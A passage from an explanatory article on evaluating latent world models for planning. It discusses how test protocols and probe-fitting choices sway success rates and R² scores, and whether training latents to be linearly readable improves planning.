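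The test protocol can affect the success rate even more than the noise does. Singh found two protocols for TwoRoom in the material released with LeWM. The released checkpoint succeeded in 84% of episodes when goals were 25 frames away and it had 50 steps to reach them, but in 14% when goals were 100 frames away and it had 150 steps. The probe score is the same under both protocols because the checkpoint is the same.

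In three of Singh's training runs, planning also did worse than random, even though a position probe had an R² of 0.99. The evaluation had used images from a simplified debugging version of the room, which looked almost identical to the real ones but were 25 times farther from the training frames than those frames were from each other. Someone who compared only the planning and probe scores might have blamed the dynamics model.

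Probe scores also depend on how the probes are fit and evaluated. In Singh's training logs, R² ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974 across a set of encoders, but the spread shrank to 0.0006 when all of them were scored on the same frames with the same method. Correlations that combine probe scores from different papers could therefore reflect differences in how people fit the probes.

Even without noise, planning success depends on more than the quality of the world model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which predicts perfectly. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot's hand and the objects closest to their target positions. On 16 robot manipulation tasks, its success rate was 92% when the targets were five steps away and 41% when they were twenty steps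 away.

Perfect predictions did not help with distant targets because short plans were scored by distance to the target. As with swinging up a pole, this scoring does not reward a necessary detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. The learned world model had a 40% success rate with the same distant targets. Planning success on that test could hardly be used to tell a perfect world model from an imperfect one.

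The same learned model's success rate also depended on the planning setup. For distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues report success rates of 23% when the robot carried out its plan without looking again, 30% when it replanned from new observations, 47% when rollouts were long enough to reach the goal, and 76% when an expert supplied nearby subgoals. Tests of whether probe scores predict planning success should therefore use rollouts long enough to reach the target, because better predictions may not improve planning when rollouts are too short.

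### Training a model to be readable

If models perform better when a linear probe can read the state from them, researchers could train for this by adding the probe's error to the model's loss. Andrii Zahorodnii tried this in a 2025 paper, *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*. He trained networks to predict the next observation in a version of the game Flappy Bird where the observations are distance readings instead of images. He trained a linear probe alongside each network and added its error on some of the true state variables to the loss.

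The extra term improved predictions on both training and test data about as much as doubling the size of the network. State variables left out of the loss also became easier to read. This is evidence that training for readability can improve imagination, at least in a small model of a simple game, but it does not show whether a planner would benefit.

Results for latent world models used for planning are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on state labels helped LeWM on PushT and Cube but did not clearly help on three other tasks. Measuring the effect of the extra loss also requires a control run trained for equally long without it, because Cheung and He's control run improved just as much as the run with the loss.

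The action loss in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* had a larger effect and was tested with better controls. The loss comes from a head that predicts actions, like the one in the inverse-only LeWM variant. On SLIM, it reduced the error of ten-step rollouts from 12.4 times the true movement per step to 1.7 times. Shuffling the actions between examples left success at 0.2%, so the extra head and training were not enough on their own. Applying the loss only to the dynamics model's predictions gave 1% success, while applying it only to the encoder gave 29.8%, so the improvement came mainly from the encoder.

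On PushT, where ordinary LeWM already keeps track of the objects, the same loss barely changed the success rate for five-step plans (98% without it, 97% with it). For ten-step plans, success rose from 53% to 83%, and for fifteen-step plans both models reached only 4%. Better latents can therefore help a working model on harder tests. But these experiments do not isolate the effect of readability, because the loss also makes latents respond to actions, which itself helps a planner.

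Once a quantity is in the training loss, a good probe score for it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the model. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(high score | good imagination) / P(high score | poor imagination)

Suppose 90% of models with good imagination have a high probe score for position, compared with 30% of models with poor imagination. A high score then triples the odds that a model imagines well. If researchers train every model to make position readable, the shares might become 99% and 95%, and a high score would barely change the odds, even if the training improved the models.

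SLIM's loss trained latents to reveal actions, so high action sensitivity afterwards was expected. Even a small loss weight of 0.1 raised sensitivity from 0.0004 to 0.55, while success reached only 12%. The fall in position error from 163 to 8.5 pixels was informative because the loss contained no positions.

Researchers who train on state labels can keep some independent evidence by leaving a few variables out of the loss and probing for those. The left-out variables must not be predictable from the trained ones. If the block usually sat next to the agent, for example, a model trained on the agent's position would also have learned roughly where the block was.
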